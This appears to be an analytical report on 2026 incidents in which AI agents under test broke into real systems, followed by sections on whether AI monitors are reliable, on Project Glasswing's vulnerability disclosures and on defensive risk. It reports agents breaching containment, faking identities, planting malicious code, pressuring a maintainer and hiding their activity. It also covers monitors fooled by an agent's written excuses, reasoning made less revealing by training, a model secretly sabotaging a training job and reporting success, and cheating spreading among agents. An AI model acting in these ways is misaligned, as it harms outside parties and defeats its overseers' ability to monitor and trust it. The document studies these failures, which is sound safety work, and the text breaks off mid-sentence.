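- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down on schedule. It went looking for a replacement and broke into a real company's system. Later it recognized the company's name, decided that the system was off limits and stopped.

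In three of the four cases, the model turned to outside systems after it failed to reach or beat its practice target. OpenAI's agents had also strayed furthest when their tasks were impossible.

### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they had no internet access, so they "arguably reasonably" mistook real systems for simulated ones. Because the research model decided to stop, Anthropic also had some hope that newer models were behaving better.

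In September Anthropic revised this view, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they had written. After a closer analysis, it identified two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

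The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, it wrote that uploading its package to the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems it saw was 2026. To check whether this was an honest mistake, researchers showed the same outputs, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79 percent of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence only about 1 percent of the time.

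Researchers also rewound the record to just before a decision, changed what the model saw and let it continue. When they gave Mythos 5 stronger signs that the internet was real, just as it was about to commit to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent. But it went ahead about 45 percent of the time with or without the stronger signs.

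Telling the model bluntly that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package as planned, but in 22 percent of replays it searched for a simulated place to upload it instead. Reminding the model to attack only the systems named in the task stopped it 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more steps since.

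Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but acted as if the organizers had permission to include it. More evidence that the company was real barely changed its behavior. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of replays in which it accessed the company's system from 69 percent to 23 percent, and nearly all the remaining cases involved only reading. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the share to zero. A sentence about permission in the original instructions might well have prevented this incident, but it is much less clear that one would have stopped Mythos 5.

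The research model's behavior was less reassuring than Anthropic had thought in July. When researchers replayed the point where it had stopped, it backed off within ten steps only 5.5 percent of the time. But when they gave it a way to abandon the task without penalty, it always quit soon after losing its target, which suggests that its attack depended heavily on having no way to quit.

Anthropic could not find a single cause in training, but it now regrets its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that some tasks are impossible, and another without them. It released the second, which employees found more usable. In a later experiment, a version trained with more exercises of this kind showed much less biased reasoning.

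### Repeating the behavior in simulations

Anthropic then built two simulated tests to see how often its models would behave this way. In one, the model could solve a capture-the-flag task only by doing more than the instructions allowed. Researchers counted the runs in which it did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code or breaking into an outsider's system. In the other, the model had an ordinary software job that it could not finish without breaching its containment.

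| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to breach containment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest models in the table, did far better than Mythos 5. But their rates of severely harmful actions, at about 30 percent, were no better than those of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. On this measure Mythos 5 looks like an unusually bad model rather than an early point on a line of steady improvement. The containment results show a clearer trend. (Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to attempt a breach, although its own figures put Sonnet 4.6 higher.)

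These percentages do not predict how often models would cause harm in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. Also, whenever the two newest models did something severely harmful, they had correctly said that their surroundings were simulated. But a model that considers it acceptable to attack a simulated company may sometimes mistake a real company for a simulated one, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

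A third simulation copied parts of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight models in the table carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38 percent of runs. This fits OpenAI's finding that the model behind most of its incident was sometimes rewarded in training for cheating and probing its surroundings, and that both behaviors became more common as training went on.

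### The British test

AISI tests what new models can do, including how much they could help an attacker. In July it was comparing a new practice network with an existing one in 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had left internet access on, partly so agents could download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it. It had not told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope.

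Between July 25 and 28, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

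One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, although nobody had given the agents a message board. Later agents found and used what it had left.

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI had no system for monitoring the test itself, so it caught the activity through general network monitoring, after the agents had been doing it for up to three days.

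It is unclear whether the agents knew that they were targeting real people. AISI said in August that it could not yet be certain when they had understood that they were acting in the real world, and that its analysis so far had given mixed results. After the public challenge, the Mythos 5 agent considered taking on a new identity to continue. This suggests that it was prepared to deceive whoever it was dealing with, but not that it believed they were real.

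Meta and Google had similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. These cases make it harder to blame the whole problem on one company's training methods or one badly built test.

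### Bad tests or misaligned models?

Out-Law, a legal news service run by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported that some commentators suspected the British incident and others like it were publicity stunts to show off powerful new products. This is unconvincing, because Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI had said anything about it, and AISI has no model to sell.

A better argument is that the testers caused the trouble. They gave models impossible tasks, told them to attack, removed the filters that would have stopped them, and either left internet access open or failed to block it. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened in properly isolated test environments, and it is very likely right. Better tests would be the easiest way to prevent most of these incidents from happening again.

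Some models behaved much worse than others in the same test, a difference that bad tests do not explain. In AISI's runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models took none in 44. Some of the agents that misbehaved had all the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. At OpenAI, the agents had clear instructions about which methods counted, and they defeated barriers meant to contain them.

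The evidence best supports a combination of faulty tests and misalignment. The tests gave the models an opportunity, and often a reason, to misbehave, and misalignment explains why they did. The misalignment seems to have been fairly narrow. Anthropic found no sign that its models had any goal except finishing their tasks, and even the OpenAI agents that drifted from their own tasks were mostly helping others cheat on theirs. Such a model is unlikely to attack anyone while helping a customer with a spreadsheet, but it is poorly suited to tests where it is instructed to attack something and has no legitimate way to succeed.

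OpenAI and Anthropic both point out that the protections on their released models would have blocked much of this behavior. In OpenAI's early experiments, the instructions from its coding product cut the rate at which models attacked forbidden systems by more than 99%. These protections should reassure customers, but they do little for people whose systems a test might reach, because capability evaluations deliberately remove many of the protections.

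Irregular, which built Anthropic's tests, said that uncovering such problems "only further demonstrates the need for rigorous testing", according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*. The incidents revealed misalignment that Anthropic's pre-release checks had missed, but the companies whose systems the models entered had not agreed to take part in the tests. Anthropic's simulations later reproduced much of the behavior without accessing anyone's real systems, although researchers designed them only after learning from the real incidents what to look for.

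## Can a possibly misaligned model be a reliable monitor?

A monitor that blocked dangerous actions in real time might have stopped most of the 2026 break-ins before they reached anyone. But the monitors developers use are also models, often from the same family as the models they monitor, and may have the same faults. The evidence so far suggests that such monitors are well worth having but are not reliable enough to replace containment.

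### How a monitor works

A typical monitor works in four steps:

1. It receives a record of what an agent has done or is about to do. The record may include the agent's instructions, its commands, their results and its written reasoning.
2. It compares the record with a description of what to look for, such as an attempt to leave the test environment.
3. It scores how likely or how serious a violation is.
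4. If the score is low, it lets the action pass. If the score is above a set threshold, it flags the record for a person or blocks the action.

A live monitor checks an agent's actions while the agent is working. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that the company built after the July incidents. It looks for attempts to break out of a test and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An offline monitor reads the record afterward, so it can consider the whole run but may discover harm too late to prevent it. Before the incidents, Anthropic mostly relied on offline checks of a sample of its test records.

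Monitors can miss a violation in three quite different ways:

- Ordinary error: the monitor misreads the record, or its threshold is too high. A more capable monitor should make fewer of these errors.
- Shared blind spot: the monitor and the agent make the same mistake, perhaps because they learned from similar data. A second monitor of the same kind will probably make it too.
- Deliberate failure to report: the monitor recognizes the violation and lets it pass because the monitor itself is misaligned. Making it more capable could make this harder to detect.

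Lowering the threshold for flagging a run reduces ordinary misses but creates false alarms, which soon outnumber real ones if violations are rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 involves a break-in, and a monitor catches 95 percent of break-ins but also flags 1 percent of harmless runs. It will raise about 105 false alarms for every break-in it catches, and the people who check its flags will get used to dismissing them.

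### Models that make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much the mistakes of different models overlap. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure has to subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

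For example, suppose two unrelated models each answer 80 percent of a set of five-option questions correctly. They will both be right 64 percent of the time and pick the same wrong option another 1 percent of the time, so their expected agreement is 65 percent. If two such models actually agree 79 percent of the time, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.4. A score of 0 means the models are no more alike than expected by chance. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in every option.

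The team then had 39 models answer 8,707 questions, both as multiple choice and in their own words. Nine judge models marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the team controlled for it. One large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model 71 percent correct and a Llama model 67 percent correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51 percent to 41 percent.

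Using a monitor from another company may not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, the strongest monitors are also the most likely to make the same mistakes as a strong agent.

These results come from exam questions and from models that are now about two years old, and they show a correlation without establishing its cause. A judge that accepts a wrong answer because it would have given the same one is only a rough stand-in for a monitor that overlooks a break-in. The concern is still practical, because METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of an attack in which that model had taken part.

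### How Anthropic's monitors did on its own incidents

Anthropic tested its monitors on the records of the three incidents it had studied most closely. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior, although Anthropic did not give a rate. It had built them after the incidents to detect this kind of escape, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would detect unexpected behavior.

The other monitors had broader jobs and gave more varied results:

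| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking classifiers from released models | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto mode, which checks a coding agent's actions | 66% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged | Flagged after the model wrote about the harm |

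The classifiers look best in this table but are useless for hacking tests. They flagged the instructions for describing an attack, before the models had done anything, so they would have blocked the tests themselves. Auto mode also flags too much for these tests, but it may have done poorly on the research model because it was too permissive. Anthropic had told it to allow normal capture-the-flag activity, and this run looked unusually normal. A monitor for a red-teamer needs to be told which targets are permitted, and Anthropic now asks outside testers to give their monitors that information.

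The offline monitor's failure is more worrying. The monitor used Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, to review what Mythos 5 had done and written. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1 percent to about 50 percent.

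The monitor could therefore recognize the attack but accepted the attacker's excuse for it. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 had also been much better at recognizing real systems when they saw each output without the history of the run, so the information a monitor is given may matter as much as the choice of model.

Removing the reasoning is not a complete solution, because it can also make the monitor miss harm. The offline monitor caught the research model only because the model noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it. The monitor flagged none of the model's commands or their results. A developer could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate anything that either run flags. This would roughly double the cost of monitoring and produce more false alarms.

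### Cheating that spreads after a monitor rejects it

Even a monitor that judges correctly may not stop other agents from copying what it rejects. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. Their instructions forbade cheating, but they could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it.

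In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in their team's shared record then cheated too, even though the record marked nearly all the cheats as rejected.

Approval made the problem much worse. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. In another experiment, a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying only from 96 percent to 68 percent. Vaid suggests that acceptance works as permission, while the code itself shows other agents how to cheat. Rejection withdraws the permission, but other agents can still see the method, so keeping rejected work out of the shared record would probably help.

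Explaining the problem also reduced cheating. When an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 18 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the warning. The same kind of warning had much less effect once the cheat had been accepted in the record, and 82 percent of agents still cheated.

The habit also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39 percent cheated. Replacing an agent that has seen cheating may work better than correcting it.

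Models differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model's good record in one setting may not hold in another. The experiments covered only programming problems, and in most the researcher planted the first cheat. They don't show whether a monitor that reads thousands of cheats would eventually start approving them, though the reviewer that approved 1 in 172 is reassuring.

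### Would a model deliberately fail to report?

Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google's Argon model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* explains how Google built such tests for earlier models. Researchers gave a model ordinary coding work in Google's real safety code, without planting any flaws. In one test, the model reviewed a series of changes that included an upgrade to the system for detecting scheming models. Only a misaligned model would have had a reason to invent an excuse for rejecting the upgrade. In separate simulated scenarios, the earlier Gemini models misbehaved about 2 to 3 percent of the time. The researchers did not think these models were consistently pursuing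 hidden aims, and attributed much of the misbehavior to role-playing and overeagerness.

Argon's result is encouraging but limited. A model that declines to weaken a monitor may still not be an honest monitor itself, and it may behave well because it recognizes the test. UK AISI gives such recognition as one reason its own tests cannot rule out sabotage. It found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotaging safety work at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not seem to have the problem. Given these differences, a good result for one model is weak evidence about the next.

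Developers have sometimes relied on a model's inability to deceive them. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, argues that a model very likely cannot scheme successfully if it fails tests of whether it understands its situation and can get around oversight. This argument was reasonable for earlier Gemini models, but it offers no reassurance about a model that passes the tests.

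Some models conceal what they have done. Anthropic simulated a safety project at an AI company to see whether models would secretly change the work instead of refusing or raising a concern. Cyber Magazine (2026) describes what appears to be one of these runs. Gemini made a training job ineffective, reported success, and admitted the deception only when questioned directly. It said it had put its own view of the experiment's safety ahead of its instructions. A model could therefore hide things from its overseers for what it considers a good reason.

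Written reasoning can expose this kind of plan, but training can make it less revealing. During one of Argon's training runs, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. A monitor that counted only the shortcuts the model discussed would have shown a large improvement.

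Other developers have made similar mistakes. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, Anthropic exposed Mythos Preview's chain of thought to its training signal in about 8 percent of episodes. OpenAI also let the models that graded some of its training runs see the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which included evidence that monitors could still rely on the reasoning. Such accidents don't always make the reasoning unreliable for monitoring, but Google's experience shows that they can.

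### Weaker models, people and Scientist AI

Researchers are studying whether one untrusted model can usefully check another. The alternatives avoid some of the risk of a misaligned monitor, but each has its own drawbacks.

A weaker model is cheap to run and may have different blind spots from the model it monitors. Goel and colleagues found that strong models learned more from weaker supervisors when the two made different mistakes. But an older or weaker model may miss subtle sabotage, and it may itself be untrustworthy. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic used as its offline monitor, often took severely harmful actions in the company's simulated hacking test.

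Developers can monitor for some dangers without using a model. AISI discovered the July activity in its test through an ordinary network alert, and persuasive reasoning has no effect on whether a network rule raises an alert. However, rules catch only what someone thought to look for.

People can investigate an unexpected flag and ask the team involved what happened, but they can't read everything. Reading the 9.2 million records that Anthropic's first scan picked out, at five minutes each, would take one person more than 380 years of full-time work. Anthropic also found that reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about flawed training exercises as false positives, so some of the exercises stayed in use too long. By the spring of 2026, problems were arriving faster than its staff could deal with them.

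In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI that would have no goals and take no actions in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the evidence, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. As a monitor, it would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause harm and block the action if the probability was too high.

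This approach might have worked well on Mythos 5. The offline monitor treated the environment as simulated, whereas Scientist AI should also assign some probability to its being real. Even a small probability would justify blocking a malware upload.

A system without goals would have no motive to hide a violation, but it could still make ordinary errors. It would also learn from much of the same data as other models, so it might share their blind spots. Developers would have to train a new kind of system that could predict the effects of a frontier agent's actions, and show that the training had not given it goals by accident. They would also need to control who could use it, since someone could build an agent from it by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal.

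## Does giving dangerous capabilities to defenders first make others safer?

A model that can break into systems can also help their owners find the weak points. Anthropic's Project Glasswing tries to use this ability for defense before criminals have anything comparable. So far it has found flaws much faster than people have repaired them, so it is doubtful how much the program has protected anyone outside it.

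### The plan

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to 11 large organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million worth of use. In June, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it added about 150 organizations, including some in power, water and health care.

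The plan could protect people far beyond these organizations because many systems share the same software. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed the flaw, and anyone who installs the new version is safe from that attack.

After a flaw is found, someone still has to check that it is real, tell the maintainers, write a fix and get users to install it, preferably before attackers have a similar model.

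### From discovery to repair

Anthropic has used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it publishes running totals of the results. The May totals in the table come from Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), and from a security mailing list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The later totals come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) last updated on November 2.

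| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,587 (among those the model rated serious) | 6,009 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of disclosed flaws with a known patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500. The 4,500 include some false alarms and problems too minor to fix, because 3,225 of the November disclosures went straight to maintainers without outside review. On the other hand, thousands of confirmed findings had not yet gone to maintainers by that route, partly because Anthropic and its reviewers lacked the capacity to report them.

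In May, Anthropic pointed out that most maintainers had had little time to respond, and that it might be missing patches released without an announcement. By November, the lack of time was a weaker explanation. Anthropic had also said that it was adding to the load on "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

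Companies can repair their own code faster than volunteers can repair open-source code. Glasswing partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That total comes from a survey of only some partners and counts flaws whether or not they were fixed, so it is hard to tell how much Glasswing has achieved even in companies' own code. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that the program had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

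Anthropic responded to the shortage of reviewers by letting maintainers do the reviewing. Its *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes a free service that sends reports no human has checked to projects that request them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, applied to join at the end of October. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that they received 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email on November 5. The curl team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classified 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no problem at all. The remaining report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

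Stenberg, who leads the project, still thought the reports were of high quality, since 41 of the 45 found something worth fixing. But he thought they were far too long and too often described bugs as vulnerabilities, and he said curl might leave if the findings stayed this trivial. Two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still open. Maintainers who spend time on theoretical bugs have less time to fix dangerous ones.

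This doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of the findings its outside reviewers checked were real. The reviewers looked first at findings that seemed serious, and they counted a bug as real even if its maintainer would probably never fix it. The percentage is evidence that the model rarely reports bugs that don't exist, but not that 94 percent of its findings matter.

Critics have also made mistakes with the numbers. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gave the number of fixes as 217, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated it. That is the number of entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the total on its dashboard was 629. VulnCheck also took a jump in duplicate entries as a sign that other people were finding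 and fixing the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these duplicates as repeats of its own findings, so they show that the count of candidates is inflated but not that anyone else found the flaws first. Even with the higher figure, most disclosed flaws remain unpatched.

### Why an unrepaired flaw is a hazard

A flaw that nobody has noticed is dangerous only if an attacker discovers it. Once a defender has written it up, an attacker can also learn about it in other ways, such as stealing the report from Anthropic, a reviewer or a maintainer. Releasing a fix also exposes information about the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed, then target people who haven't installed the update.

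Disclosure deadlines create another risk. By convention, finders publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. The deadline pressures maintainers who would otherwise ignore a report, but it can also give attackers the details of a flaw that an overworked volunteer hasn't gotten to yet.

However, Anthropic did not put these flaws in the software. Attackers could find them independently, and this becomes more likely as their models improve. Whether finding a flaw helps therefore depends on three quantities: the share *f* of findings that maintainers patch, the share *a* that attackers would have found anyway, and the chance that the list of findings leaks. If a leak would expose every unpatched flaw, finding them reduces the number that attackers know about as long as the chance of a leak stays below

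(*f* × *a*) / ((1 − *f*) × (1 − *a*))

Here are three invented cases:

| Patched | Attackers would find anyway | Finding helps if the chance of a leak is below |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 20% | 3% |
| 60% | 20% | 38% |
| 12% | 60% | 20% |

The calculation is crude because it treats all flaws as equally serious and ignores patches that arrive after the leak. But it shows why repair matters so much. If few flaws are patched, even a small chance of a leak can cancel the benefit of searching, while a defender who gets most flaws patched can tolerate a much larger chance. It also shows why the case for searching gets stronger as attackers get better at finding flaws on their own.

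VulnCheck found 442 entries in the main public catalog of vulnerabilities that it could credit to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited only two of them, which is somewhat reassuring about the danger so far. The low number could mean that maintainers fixed the others in time, that attackers had little use for them, or that some attacks went unnoticed. It is weak evidence about the thousands of flaws that are still secret.

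Anthropic tries to be accountable for those secret findings without exposing them. For each one, it publishes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that nobody can turn back into the original text. When Anthropic publishes the finding itself, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. A match shows that Anthropic had written the report by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw was real or important.

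### The breach on launch day

The model can leak too. The small group in the private Discord chat gained access to it on the day of the announcement. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), citing Bloomberg's investigation, reports that the group guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic named its other models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the group learned how Anthropic named them from an earlier leak at Mercor, a startup that helps companies train AI. The member who worked for an Anthropic contractor helped the group get in.

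The group collected information about unreleased models and said it was acting out of curiosity. It used Mythos regularly for two weeks and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, but reportedly carried out no cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the group's access had extended beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own core systems.

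This was a clear case of diversion. The outsiders only had to find a contractor with weaker controls than Anthropic's own. The outcome was harmless because of who got in, and a criminal group with the same access could have spent those two weeks looking for ways into banks.

This was still less serious than theft of the model would have been, because Anthropic could cut off access. But cutting off access would not have recovered any working attack that someone had already copied.

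Anthropic has since found a way to share some of the model's benefit without giving customers direct access to it. SecurityWeek reported in August that Anthropic's Claude Security product uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and returns a list of findings, so the customer can't give the model arbitrary instructions. The customer still receives dangerous information, but it is mostly about the customer's own software.

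In October, Anthropic also divided direct access into three tiers. The Hacker News reports results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 attack tasks, both without special access and in the lower two tiers. Without special access, every task was blocked at the first prompt. In the lowest tier, for people who investigate attacks and analyze flaws, safeguards blocked 46 tasks. In the middle tier, for authorized red-teamers, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards. The tiers reduce the number of people who can misuse the full capability, but anyone who steals a red-teamer's account would get that capability too.

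### Was Mythos better than what defenders already had?

In June the security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" that the press had covered uncritically. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also found it suspicious that so few of its findings had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it instead of releasing the details.

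The low number of patches has an ordinary explanation. As one of Schneier's readers suggested, the maintainers were overwhelmed. Another reader pointed out that without the missing details, Schneier also couldn't be sure that Mythos was no better. Anthropic had good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, too. But Schneier was right that outsiders had to take most of Anthropic's claims on trust, and the hashes only partly solve this.

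His comparison with other models holds up better in one respect than in another. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organization Epoch AI, distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw in an attack. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reported a significant improvement in multi-step attacks.

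Epoch AI found the evidence on discovery much less clear. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 organizations were 262 percent above their 2025 average. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The startup AISLE said even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

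If Epoch AI is right, the evidence supports withholding Mythos more strongly than it supports the claim that defenders needed it. Mythos improved most clearly at writing working attacks, the skill an attacker needs most, while defenders could have started much of the search for flaws with models they already had. Mythos was still useful to defenders, because writing a working attack is a good way to prove that a flaw is real. It also raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which saves human time, the scarcest resource in the process.

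### How long did the head start last?

In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of trend in April, which suggests that such models would be ordinary by November, slightly earlier than Anthropic expected.

Defenders may have had hardly any head start in the ability to find flaws. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, notes that models already had sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025 and that Claude Opus 4.6 was a notable improvement in February 2026.

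It is harder to date when exploitation capabilities became widely available, because a model can be on general sale with its hacking abilities restricted. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, on general sale on June 9, nine weeks after announcing Glasswing. But according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), safeguards on its generally available models block most hacking work. In July, an OpenAI model already on sale took part in the attack on Hugging Face, though in a test without its usual filters. By October, Opus 5.5 was completing 68 percent of the 50 attack tasks. Epoch AI lists 29 percent for Mythos Preview on the same benchmark. If the scoring is comparable, Anthropic's standard product scored more than twice as high as the model it had considered too dangerous to release six months earlier.

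Defenders' head start over criminals ends when criminals can use such a model without safeguards, by stealing access, bypassing the safeguards or downloading an open model. Safeguards on commercial models may therefore have made the head start last beyond the date when rivals caught up technically. But even seven months would have been too short for the open-source part of Glasswing, where about seven in eight disclosed flaws still had no known patch at the end of that time. Defenders would probably have used the lead better by paying people to check and repair flaws than by finding another 10,000 candidate flaws.

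### A biological weakness that a few people could repair

Microsoft researchers faced a similar problem with DNA. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous organism or toxin. A team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz tested whether AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software no longer recognized them. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, describes the results.

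The team used freely available AI tools to design tens of thousands of protein variants and ran them through four screening programs, which missed many of them. They never made the proteins, which kept the test safe but meant they could only predict which variants would still be harmful.

The researchers then treated the weakness much as security experts treat a software flaw. They reported it privately to people who could repair it, including the makers of the screening software, and helped them develop and test updates. The updated programs caught an average of about 97 percent of the variants most likely to work. The team waited until after these repairs to publish its paper. It left out the most sensitive data and code and gave them to IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, which decides who may see them.

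This went more smoothly than Glasswing, largely because the repair was simpler. The team had to report one kind of weakness to a few software makers, and each updated program protects against every dangerous order it screens. Glasswing had to report thousands of unrelated flaws to hundreds of projects, and most users are protected only after they install an update themselves.

Anthropic withheld the capability itself, but the Microsoft team could restrict only its results because the protein-design tools were already public. Keeping the data private makes it slower and harder for a skilled person to try to reproduce those results with the same tools. The lasting protection comes from the updated screening software, which has no effect at companies that don't screen their orders.

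## When does a defense add more risk than it removes?

The Microsoft team was able to test DNA screening without making any dangerous proteins. When a defensive program has to handle the real danger, simple arithmetic shows which facts determine whether it averts more risk than it adds.

### How many sites are too many?

Suppose an attack has a probability *p* of happening in any year, and a defensive program would prevent a fraction *e* of attacks. The program works at *n* sites, each of which has a probability *r* of releasing the dangerous agent in any year. If a release does as much harm as an attack, the program makes people safer only while

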